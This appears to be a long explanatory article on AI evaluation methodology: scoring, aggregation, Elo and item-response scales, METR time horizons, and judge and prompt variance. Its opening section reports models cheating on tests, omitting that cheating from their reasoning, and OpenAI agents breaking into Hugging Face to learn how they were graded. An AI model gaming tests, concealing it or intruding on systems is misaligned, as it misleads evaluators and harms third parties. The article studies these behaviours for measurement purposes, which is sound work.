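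Asking the tested model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's hacking tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI uses a judge model to search for cases of cheating, treats the resulting counts as lower bounds, and has people review the transcripts before it publishes a capability result.

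Evaluators can also plant shortcuts and have a program detect when an agent uses one, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does with a set of command-line tasks. This method doesn't need a judge model to measure how often models cheat. It can't reveal whether an agent exploited a flaw that nobody knew about, which is the main difficulty with existing benchmarks.

### The same rule affects models unequally

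How cheating is scored can change how models compare, because some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the other rates, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

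To see what such differences could do to a capability score, suppose that each model solves 60% of the tasks on which it doesn't cheat, and that every cheating attempt gets a pass. The cheating rates below are Gray Swan's, but the scores are hypothetical:

| Model | Cheating rate | Score, cheating as failure | Score, cheating left out | Score, cheating as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | **59.5%** | 60% | 60.3% |
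| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57.5% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 55.2% | 60% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 29.5% | 60% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 22.3% | 60% | **85.1%** |

Counting cheating as success instead of failure exactly reverses the models' ranking. This choice changes Astra's score by less than one point and Flash's by almost 63.

An evaluator can't simply use Gray Swan's rates to correct the scores on another benchmark. Gray Swan's definition is broader than METR's and includes crossing a boundary to finish a job, such as deleting a file that another team still needs. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, the same as Fable's, has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the same model may behave quite differently on another benchmark.

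Evaluators also can't predict how often a model will cheat from its capability or its developer. AISI found no clear trend in cheating rates with capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate that METR had detected in a public model, while the company's later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest on Gray Swan's test. Evaluators therefore have to check each model's runs for cheating.

### Is exploiting a flaw a capability?

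There is a reasonable case for giving some credit, because finding a flaw in a test can take considerable skill, and sometimes it is the skill that evaluators are most worried about. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to learn how an evaluation was grading them. An evaluator who recorded those attempts only as failures would leave out strong evidence of hacking ability.

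The case against scoring rule-breaking attempts as successes is that a shortcut may exist only in the test. A model that copies its answer from the paper behind a research question has shown that it can search, but a scientist with a new question has no such paper to find. Counting the copied answer as a success would make the model look better at research than it is.

These positions conflict only if the evaluator has to give a single score. The break-in is evidence of hacking ability and the copied answer is evidence of search ability, but neither shows that the model can do the task it avoided. Which successes should count depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. In another of CAISI's hacking benchmarks, several models produced the required effect on a server without using the software vulnerability that the task was about. They didn't show that they could exploit that vulnerability,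 but their method would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the server.

METR's usual rule is therefore a sensible default for measuring the intended ability, but it can be harsh. AISI found that models often described their cheating as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Under METR's rule, a model that could have solved the task honestly can get 0 partly because the instructions were unclear. The best remedy is to clarify the rules, remove the shortcut and run the task again, although this takes time and the model may find another shortcut. Evaluators should remove a task for every model if it has no honest solution, as was the case with one that AISI had set up wrongly and some of the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

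The usual rule may instead be too lenient for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, because a successful cheat looks like finished work, while a failed attempt is often obvious. That person might want to subtract points for cheating, as some tests do for wrong answers.

When a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator can report two scores, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success. If the evaluator has found all the cheating, the model's success rate under the rules should lie between the two. The wider the gap, the more the choice between the scores matters and the less readers should rely on either. The evaluator should also report how many attempts involved cheating, how they looked for it, and which tasks had no honest attempts.

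Undetected cheating makes the lower number too high. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are honest successes and 20 are successful cheats, and the evaluator detects only 15 of the cheats. The reported range will be 45% to 60%, when the lower end should be 40%. If the model cheated only on attempts it would otherwise have failed, its real success rate is 40%, which is below the reported range.

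## How are many results combined into one number?

After scoring every attempt, including any that broke the rules, an evaluator usually has to combine hundreds or thousands of item scores into one number or ranking. Most evaluators take an average. Others rate models by how often they beat each other, place them on a statistical scale of ability, or estimate how long a task they can handle. Each method involves deciding how much a gain on one test is worth compared with a gain on another, which evaluators can't determine from the results alone.

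### What a point is worth

Using a weighted average means assuming that a point is worth the same anywhere on a test and that strengths can make up for weaknesses. If two tests have equal weight, a 10-point gain in coding cancels out a 10-point loss in chemistry.

A test's influence on the ranking depends on how much models' scores on it vary, as well as on its weight. Suppose two tests each count for half, and models score between 90% and 94% on the first and between 20% and 70% on the second. The first test can separate two models' totals by at most 2 points and the second by up to 25, so the second almost entirely determines the ranking. A saturated test therefore loses influence even if its weight stays the same.

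Rescaling a test also changes its influence. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average, so evaluators often subtract that and stretch the remainder to fill the scale: (score − 25)/75. This can change which model comes first:

| Model | Four-option test | Written test | Average | Average after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 50% | **43.3%** |
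| B | 45% | 57% | **51%** | 41.8% |

The correction increases A's lead on the first test from 15 points to 20, which is more than B's 17-point lead on the second.

Another common method divides each result by that of a reference system. Fleming and Wallace showed what can go wrong in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), a paper about comparing the speed of computers. Take two computers and two programs, where a shorter running time is better:

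| Computer | Program 1 | Program 2 | Average ratio, X as reference | Average ratio, Y as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 second | 10 seconds | **1.00** | 5.05 |
| Y | 10 seconds | 1 second | 5.05 | **1.00** |

Suppose two computers, X and Y, run the same two programs. Y takes 10 times as long as X on one program and a tenth as long on the other, so with X as the reference, Y's average relative time is 5.05. With Y as the reference, X's average is also 5.05. The reference computer therefore looks about five times as fast as the other, whichever one is chosen. If the numbers were test scores, where higher is better, the same arithmetic would favour the system that isn't the reference.

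Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for ratios, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. In this example, it is √(10 × 0.1) = 1 for both computers, whichever is the reference. But a single zero makes the result zero, which is a problem for hard tests that many models fail completely. The geometric mean doesn't measure how long anyone's work would take, either. If someone runs program 1 nine times for every run of program 2, X needs 19 seconds and Y needs 91. That person should weight the programs by how often they run them.

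### Ten equal domains

Few evaluators know their users' workload well enough to base weights on it, so many give every part of a test equal weight. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that covers ten domains, each worth 10%. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weighting isn't neutral, since it assumes that every ability matters equally. A system that scores 90% on processing speed and nothing on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points for its speed, although it can't build on experience. Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that are more central to intelligence. The proposed weights combine how strongly people's results in each domain correlate with their general intelligence and a judgement about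 which abilities the others depend on. The correlation makes up 60% to 90% of the weight, and Reynolds wants evaluators to report how the total score changes across that range.

The table shows Reynolds's example weights, along with an imaginary model that Reynolds uses elsewhere in the paper:

| Domain | Equal weights | Reynolds's weights | Imaginary model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10% | 14% | 85 |
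| General knowledge | 10% | 13% | 80 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 13% | 70 |
| Working memory | 10% | 12% | 72 |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 12% | 75 |
| Visual processing | 10% | 8% | 68 |
| Auditory processing | 10% | 8% | 60 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 7% | 45 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10% | 7% | 50 |
| Processing speed | 10% | 6% | 90 |

This model scores 69.5 with equal weights and 71.3 with Reynolds's. The two totals can differ by at most 14 points. A system would reach that limit if it were perfect in the first five domains and scored zero in the rest, which would give it 50 with equal weights and 64 with Reynolds's.

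The new weights don't fix the problem Reynolds starts with. A system that scores 0 on long-term storage and 100 on everything else gets 90 with equal weights and 93 with Reynolds's, because storage now counts for less. No modest change of weights would help much, since an average always lets other strengths make up for a missing ability. If storage is indispensable, the evaluator needs a rule that prevents this, such as a minimum score in every domain. Cognition's blockers in FrontierCode work this way within a single task. Reynolds also proposes separately measuring whether abilities last from one session to the next, which addresses the problem more directly than changing the weights.

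The evidence for the weights comes from people, and abilities that correlate in people may not in machines. Reynolds accepts this and suggests updating the weights with experiments that weaken or strengthen one of an AI system's abilities and measure the effect on the others.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a composite of commercial and academic tests. Its four categories have equal weight, but the tests within them don't. Artificial Analysis lists these weights for the current version:

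| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks across business apps (5%); GDP.pdf, questions on long documents (5%) |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge (10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers); HLE-Diamond, a revised Humanity's Last Exam (10%) |

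When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Opus was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Erasing a one-point lead by shifting weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would mean moving about 12 of FrontierCode's 15 percentage points. The published scores are rounded, so the real figure could be quite different, but a small adjustment of those two weights doesn't seem enough to erase the lead.

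Replacing the tests can have a larger effect. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave scores for several models that also appear in the results for version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in June:

| Model | April | June, version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 52 | 44 | −8 |

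The models presumably hadn't got worse in seven weeks. Kimi went from 2 points ahead of DeepSeek to 1 point behind, and the gap between it and GPT-5.5 grew from 6 points to 12.

The same thing happened in October. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 the gap was 12 points, between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due for release. Three tests account for most of it:

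| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

All three were new or revised in version 5. Artificial Analysis had dropped the 30 of CritPt's 70 problems that seven leading models solved every time. Removing easy problems widens the gap between the scores of strong and weak models, which gives the test more influence at the same weight. Kimi still had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. How far behind open-weight models are therefore depends heavily on how much science and expert knowledge the index contains.

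### Ratings from contests

AA-Briefcase has no simple percentage score, because judge models compare pairs of reports for depth of analysis and presentation. A rating system turns the wins and losses into numbers. In the Elo system, the chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings.

| Rating lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
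| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Chess organisations update a player's rating after every game by a constant K times the difference between the actual result and the expected one. With K = 32, a player rated 100 points above their opponent gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a defeat. Recent games therefore count for more, which makes sense for people because their skill changes over time. Evaluators of AI models usually fit all the results at once with the Bradley-Terry model, because a fixed model's ability stays the same. This method uses the same formula for expected results but finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable, so the order of the contests makes no difference.

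The ratings count wins and ignore margins. If one model's reports are always slightly better and the judges always notice, that model will win every time, and its fitted lead will grow without limit. An average of quality scores would show the two models as nearly equal. Ratings are useful when nobody can say how much better one report is than another, but a large lead doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in quality.

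Judges' mistakes have the opposite effect, making a model's lead look smaller. Suppose a model has a true lead of 200 points and should win 76% of the time, but the judge picks the wrong report in 10% of comparisons. The model will then win only 71% of the time (0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.24), which corresponds to a lead of about 154 points. Artificial Analysis now uses a version of Bradley-Terry that estimates the judges' reliability from past comparisons. The change shifted the ratings but left the order of the models largely the same.

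Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 to every model's rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving GPT-5.5 at medium effort a rating of 1,000. To include the ratings in its index, it then converts them with the formula:

(rating − 500)/2,000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A rating of 1,812, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had at the launch of version 5, becomes 65.6%. A lead of 100 points adds 5 percentage points on this test and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points. The choice of range therefore acts as a second weight, although the table of weights doesn't show it.

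### Tests as voters

An evaluator can avoid combining scores from different scales by using only the order of the models on each test. The evaluator can then combine these rankings with a rule used for ranked ballots in elections, such as averaging each model's rank across the tests.

Suppose A beats B on three tests out of five and B beats A on the other two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A comes first. Then the evaluator adds a third model, C:

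| Tests | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests | A | B | C |
| Two tests | B | C | A |

Adding C pushed A from second to third on two tests but didn't change B's rank on any test. A's average rank is now 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B comes first, even though neither model's answers have changed and C is well behind both, with an average rank of 2.6.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining ranks can fully solve this. With at least three models, no rule can always produce a consistent ranking while meeting three conditions: a model that beats another on every test ranks above it, the order of two models doesn't depend on a third, and no single test determines the whole ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use more information than ranks. But averaging assumes that scores on different tests are comparable, and a change of scale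 can reverse the order of models, as the correction for guessing did.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) examined seven real benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. They measured how far each benchmark's overall ranking moved after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding weak models or rescaling a test. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tests, the more its overall ranking moved.

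A benchmark with varied tests provides more information about how models differ, but that variety also makes its overall ranking depend more on how the results are combined. Using tests that all rank the models in the same order would avoid this problem, since any sensible rule would give that order, but then one test would have been enough.

### A common scale for tests that few models share

Averages and average ranks also require every model to take every test. This rarely happens over long periods, because evaluators stop using old tests once models solve them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It puts all the models on one scale with a method similar to item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's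 public ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the same approach.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

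| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at distinguishing between models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Near the top of any benchmark, a small difference in score means a large difference in estimated capability. On ARC-AGI, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points for a model that scores 50%, but about 1 ECI point for a model that scores 95%. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

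The method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the first, Model Z takes only the second, and each scores 50%. Model Y takes both, scoring 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The formula puts Y 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's. The second benchmark is therefore 20 points harder than the first, and Z is 20 points more capable than X.

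The conclusion depends on Y being equally good at both kinds of task. If Y is unusually weak at the second kind, and a typical model of its overall ability would have scored 50% there, the second benchmark is only 10 points harder and Z's real lead is 10 points. When many models are tested on both benchmarks, such errors partly cancel, unless the models share the same weakness.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and chose the assumption for its simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, their formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores, but its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if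 it is very good in its own field, and Epoch AI offers separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It also warns that developers may publish only their best results, which is one reason Epoch AI runs its own tests.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with Elo ratings. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Stretching one part of the scale would keep the models in the same order, and a differently shaped curve could then fit the same scores.

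The distances between models' scores matter when people use the scores in further calculations. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar scale to estimate how fast the price of AI of a given quality was falling. Its main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Removing benchmarks that showed signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998) but moved the estimate by 0.49 log points. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the distances between models are right, and any claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on those distances.

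### Time horizons and their slope

METR's time horizon uses almost the same formula, but measures difficulty in human working time. This gives the scale a unit that people understand. METR models the chance that an AI succeeds at a task as:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.

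The formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes the same difference to a model's odds of success, but Fithian found that this isn't true for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. It also assumes that the success rate falls towards zero on very long tasks. That is wrong for multiple-choice questions, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds a term for guessing. If the chance of guessing correctly is 25%, a model succeeds 62.5% of the time at its horizon, because it solves half the questions and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly.

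METR also assigns weights to the tasks in its task set. The 228 tasks in the January 2026 version belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the influence of a task that is alone in its family. It would have 16 times the influence if every task counted equally, and the same influence if every family did.

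A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses. The formula can be rearranged to give the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The result depends strongly on the slope, as two imaginary models with the same 50% horizon show:

| Success rate | Horizon, slope 1 | Horizon, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
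| 80% | **3 hours** | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | **80 minutes** | 18 minutes |
| 99% | **7 minutes** | 20 seconds |

The 50% horizon alone doesn't distinguish between the two models. The first is much more reliable on short tasks, but on 48-hour tasks it succeeds only 20% of the time, compared with 30% for the second. Someone who needs dependable help with one-hour jobs should prefer the first, while someone who can check the results and discard failures might prefer the second for very long jobs.

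Estimating the slope together with the horizon means that failing very easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon, by making the fitted curve shallower. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the formula predicts that a model will fail a one-minute task only 0.14% of the time. Real models fail such tasks more often, perhaps through carelessness. Each failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the fitting procedure produces a shallower one. With the same horizon and a slope of 0.6, the predicted failure rate is 1.9%.

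A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks. If results on tasks of about six hours fix the success rate there at 60%, the curve reaches 50% at 9 hours with a slope of 1, but at almost 12 hours with a slope of 0.6. Results on longer tasks could correct this, but the January 2026 task set had few of them.

METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons after changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

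One remedy is to give every model the same slope. METR compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and curves with a single shared slope did best. The data apparently contain too little information to estimate each model's slope reliably. But a shared slope also means that models rank in the same order at every success rate, so the curves can't show that one model is more reliable on short tasks than another with the same 50% horizon.

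Errors in human task times affect METR's time horizons more than the horizons' growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test what would happen if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect long and short tasks differently.

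### Reporting a profile

An evaluator can also publish the separate results without combining them, or alongside the total. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, does this for models with published results. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but its category scores range from 13.0 to 40.6:

| Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40.6** | 18.9 | 13.0 | 31.7 |

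A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total as Mistral Large 4. It would score twice as high on science and much lower on office work, so most users would prefer one to the other.

The pattern of failures can matter even within a single category. *Not a Number*, by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, compares two self-driving cars that complete the same share of journeys safely. One has trouble only on winding roads in thick fog, and the other crashes occasionally in any conditions. The owner of the first car can avoid most accidents by leaving it at home in fog, but no similar precaution would work for the second.

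Burnell and colleagues found a similar contrast in a competition where AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Two agents had similar success rates, but one did well when the reward was large and close, while the other's successes followed no clear pattern. The researchers propose dividing the tasks into a grid, here by the size and distance of the reward, and reporting the success rate in each cell. If a total is necessary, they average the cells instead of the tasks, so that the total depends less on the mix of tasks. If an agent succeeded in half of 100 trials and the evaluator added 1,000 easy trials that it passed, its overall success rate would rise above 95%. If the added trials all fell into one cell of the grid, only that cell's result would change.

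This works only if the evaluator knows which features make a task difficult and has enough tasks in every cell. Splitting the results also makes each number less precise. CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems, so a score of 61% from one attempt at each would have a standard error of almost 8 points. Artificial Analysis makes five attempts at each problem, which reduces the error somewhat, but a difference of a few points on this test is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

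Readers of a profile of separate scores still have to choose weights. A company that can buy only one model has to decide whether better coding makes up for worse writing, unless one model is better at everything. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, six different models lead at least one of the nine tests. But the company knows more about its own work than the designer of a general index does, and it can use the separate scores to choose weights that match that work. Artificial Analysis now also publishes indexes for particular professions, which weight abilities by how often the work requires them. Its index for finance and accounting gives 30% of the weight to long tasks such as building spreadsheets and 25% to business knowledge.

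## Which choice moves the result most?

An evaluator with a limited budget can't test every model with every harness, prompt, judge and set of tasks. Extra testing is most useful for whichever choice affects the result most. Which choice that is depends on the kind of test, and on whether the evaluator cares about a model's score or its rank. A stricter judge may lower every model's score by 10 points without changing which one comes first.

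### Splitting up the variation

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. The theory treats a score as one of many that the evaluator could have got by making other, equally acceptable choices. In Kishore's (2026) tutorial on the method, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the evaluator first estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each choice, then uses the estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

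Suppose several models take a test of 100 open-ended tasks, with scores from 0 to 100. Each model attempts each task once, with the same prompt, and one judge model grades all the answers. A model's true score is the average it would get over all the tasks, prompts and judges that the evaluator would accept. The variance of the true scores is 36, which means a standard deviation of 6 points. These numbers and the ones below are invented:

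| Source of error | Variance for one attempt | Averaged over | Variance left in the score | Can change the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks are harder | 400 | 100 tasks | 4 | no |
| Some judges are stricter | 25 | 1 judge | 25 | no |
| Some prompts work better | 4 | 1 prompt | 4 | no |
| Some tasks suit some models | 200 | 100 tasks | 2 | yes |
| Some judges favour some models | 9 | 1 judge | 9 | yes |
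| Some prompts suit some models | 4 | 1 prompt | 4 | yes |
| Repeated runs differ | 300 | 100 attempts | 3 | yes |
| Total | | | **51** | **18** |

Task difficulty is the largest source of variance in a single attempt, but averaging over 100 tasks reduces its contribution to 4. The judge's strictness still contributes 25, about half of the total variance of 51, because there is only one judge. The standard error of a model's score is √51, or 7.1 points.

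The first three sources raise or lower all the models' scores together, so they cancel out when the evaluator compares models using the same tasks, judge and prompt. The other four affect each model differently. Their variances add up to 18, so the standard error of the gap between two models is √(2 × 18) = 6 points. The reliability of the ranking is 36/(36 + 18) = 0.67, where 1 would mean no error.

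The evaluator can now compare ways of spending more money. Each design below except the original requires 400 gradings per model:

| Design | Standard error of a score | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original (100 gradings) | 7.1 | 0.67 |
| 400 tasks | 6.7 | 0.72 |
| Four runs of each task | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| Four judges | **5.0** | 0.76 |
| Two prompts and two judges | 5.3 | **0.78** |

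The best design for measuring a model's level uses four judges, while the best one for ranking models splits the money between prompts and judges. Adding tasks helps much less. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability would be only 36/(36 + 9 + 4) = 0.73, because using a single judge and prompt would still give some models an advantage.

The calculation also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the score is meant to describe only how this judge rates answers, the judge's strictness doesn't count as error. A reliable score can still be wrong. In Kishore's simulated example, three judge models shared a bias towards longer answers, and only a separate check on length revealed it.

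### When a judge model grades the answers

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this approach to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' answers are safe. Three judge models graded 141 answers from four models, using five wordings of the instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. Differences between answers in the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but for 12.4% because it affected the judges differently.

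Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and repeating every grading eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by another 5%. Grading fewer answers with more judges would reduce the original error by 9% at no extra cost.

These percentages describe the average rating of a fixed set of answers. The four models didn't generate new answers, so the analysis leaves out variation in their behaviour. It also doesn't show how often changing the judge would change the models' ranking. AILuminate measures models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. About 94% of the answers were safe, so most of the disagreement was about a few borderline cases.

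*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of judge affects rankings. Five models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench ten times each, and the same five models graded all the answers from 1 to 10. With one answer per question and one judge, differences in the judges' strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. For GPT-5.2, averaging over the 80 questions reduces the variance between questions from 0.634 to 0.008 but leaves the variance between judges at 0.339.

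The ranking of the models also depended on which of the five was grading. Three different models came first under different judges. Qwen 2.5 7B came last according to the whole panel but tied for first when it graded the answers itself.

CyclicJudge is a method that assigns judges to answers in rotation, so that each judge grades an equal share and their differences in strictness cancel out. Zhu and colleagues compared it with three alternatives that use the same number of gradings, and measured how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

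| Who grades | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges, with fewer answers | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | **20%** |

The full panel's average scores for the top three models were 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61, so small errors could change which came first. Rankings were more stable on MindEval, a test of mental health support scored from 1 to 5, where the choice of judge affected the scores much more than the rankings. Qwen averaged 3.38 from one judge and 1.69 from another, but it came last with all five judges, and four of them put all the models in the same order.

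This study used the panel's average as its standard of accuracy. If all five judges share a bias, rotating them won't remove it. The study used only five models, and each was both a judge and a subject.

Collecting more data with one judge can make the results look more certain than they are. Messing had judge models decide matches from Arena and used the average over three judges and five prompt wordings as the target. With 2,000 matches, a 95% interval based on one judge and one wording contained the target only 78% of the time. The extra matches narrowed the interval but left it centred on one judge's verdicts.

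### When the tasks matter most

The result is different when there is no judge. Messing also analysed 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score. Prompt wording accounted for only 2.7%, and average scores under four wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%.

Messing left out a fifth wording, which didn't tell models to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were too long and got cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The percentages therefore depend on which alternatives the evaluator considers acceptable, and a single faulty one can account for more than everything else combined.

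METR's time horizons don't depend on a judge model's opinion either. In March 2026, METR listed the main sources of uncertainty in its estimates and put the choice of tasks above the choice of statistical model:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | up to 35% lower for recent models |
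| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5% to 10% for others |
| Errors in the task lengths | perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

A few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the set, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done unusually well on five research engineering tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

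METR is least sure about errors in the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which would make the best models' horizons too long.

The entries in METR's table aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from confidence intervals while the others compare particular ways of analysing the data. Their order also depends on which result the reader wants. Fitting a different curve can raise a recent model's 80% horizon by up to 100%, about as much as a different set of tasks might change its 50% horizon.

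The choice of benchmarks also matters. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built BenchPress, a method that predicts missing scores. They found that most of the pattern in the scores can be captured with two numbers per model, one for its general capability and one for whether it is relatively better at some kinds of task, such as coding, than at others.

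Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for small sets of benchmarks that best predict a model's other scores. The best set of five they found was GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which predicted the other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Carefully chosen sets did better than random sets of the same size, whether they contained one benchmark or ten. They conclude that which benchmarks an evaluator runs matters far more than how many. For example, a second mathematics contest adds little to the first because models that do well on one usually do well on the other.

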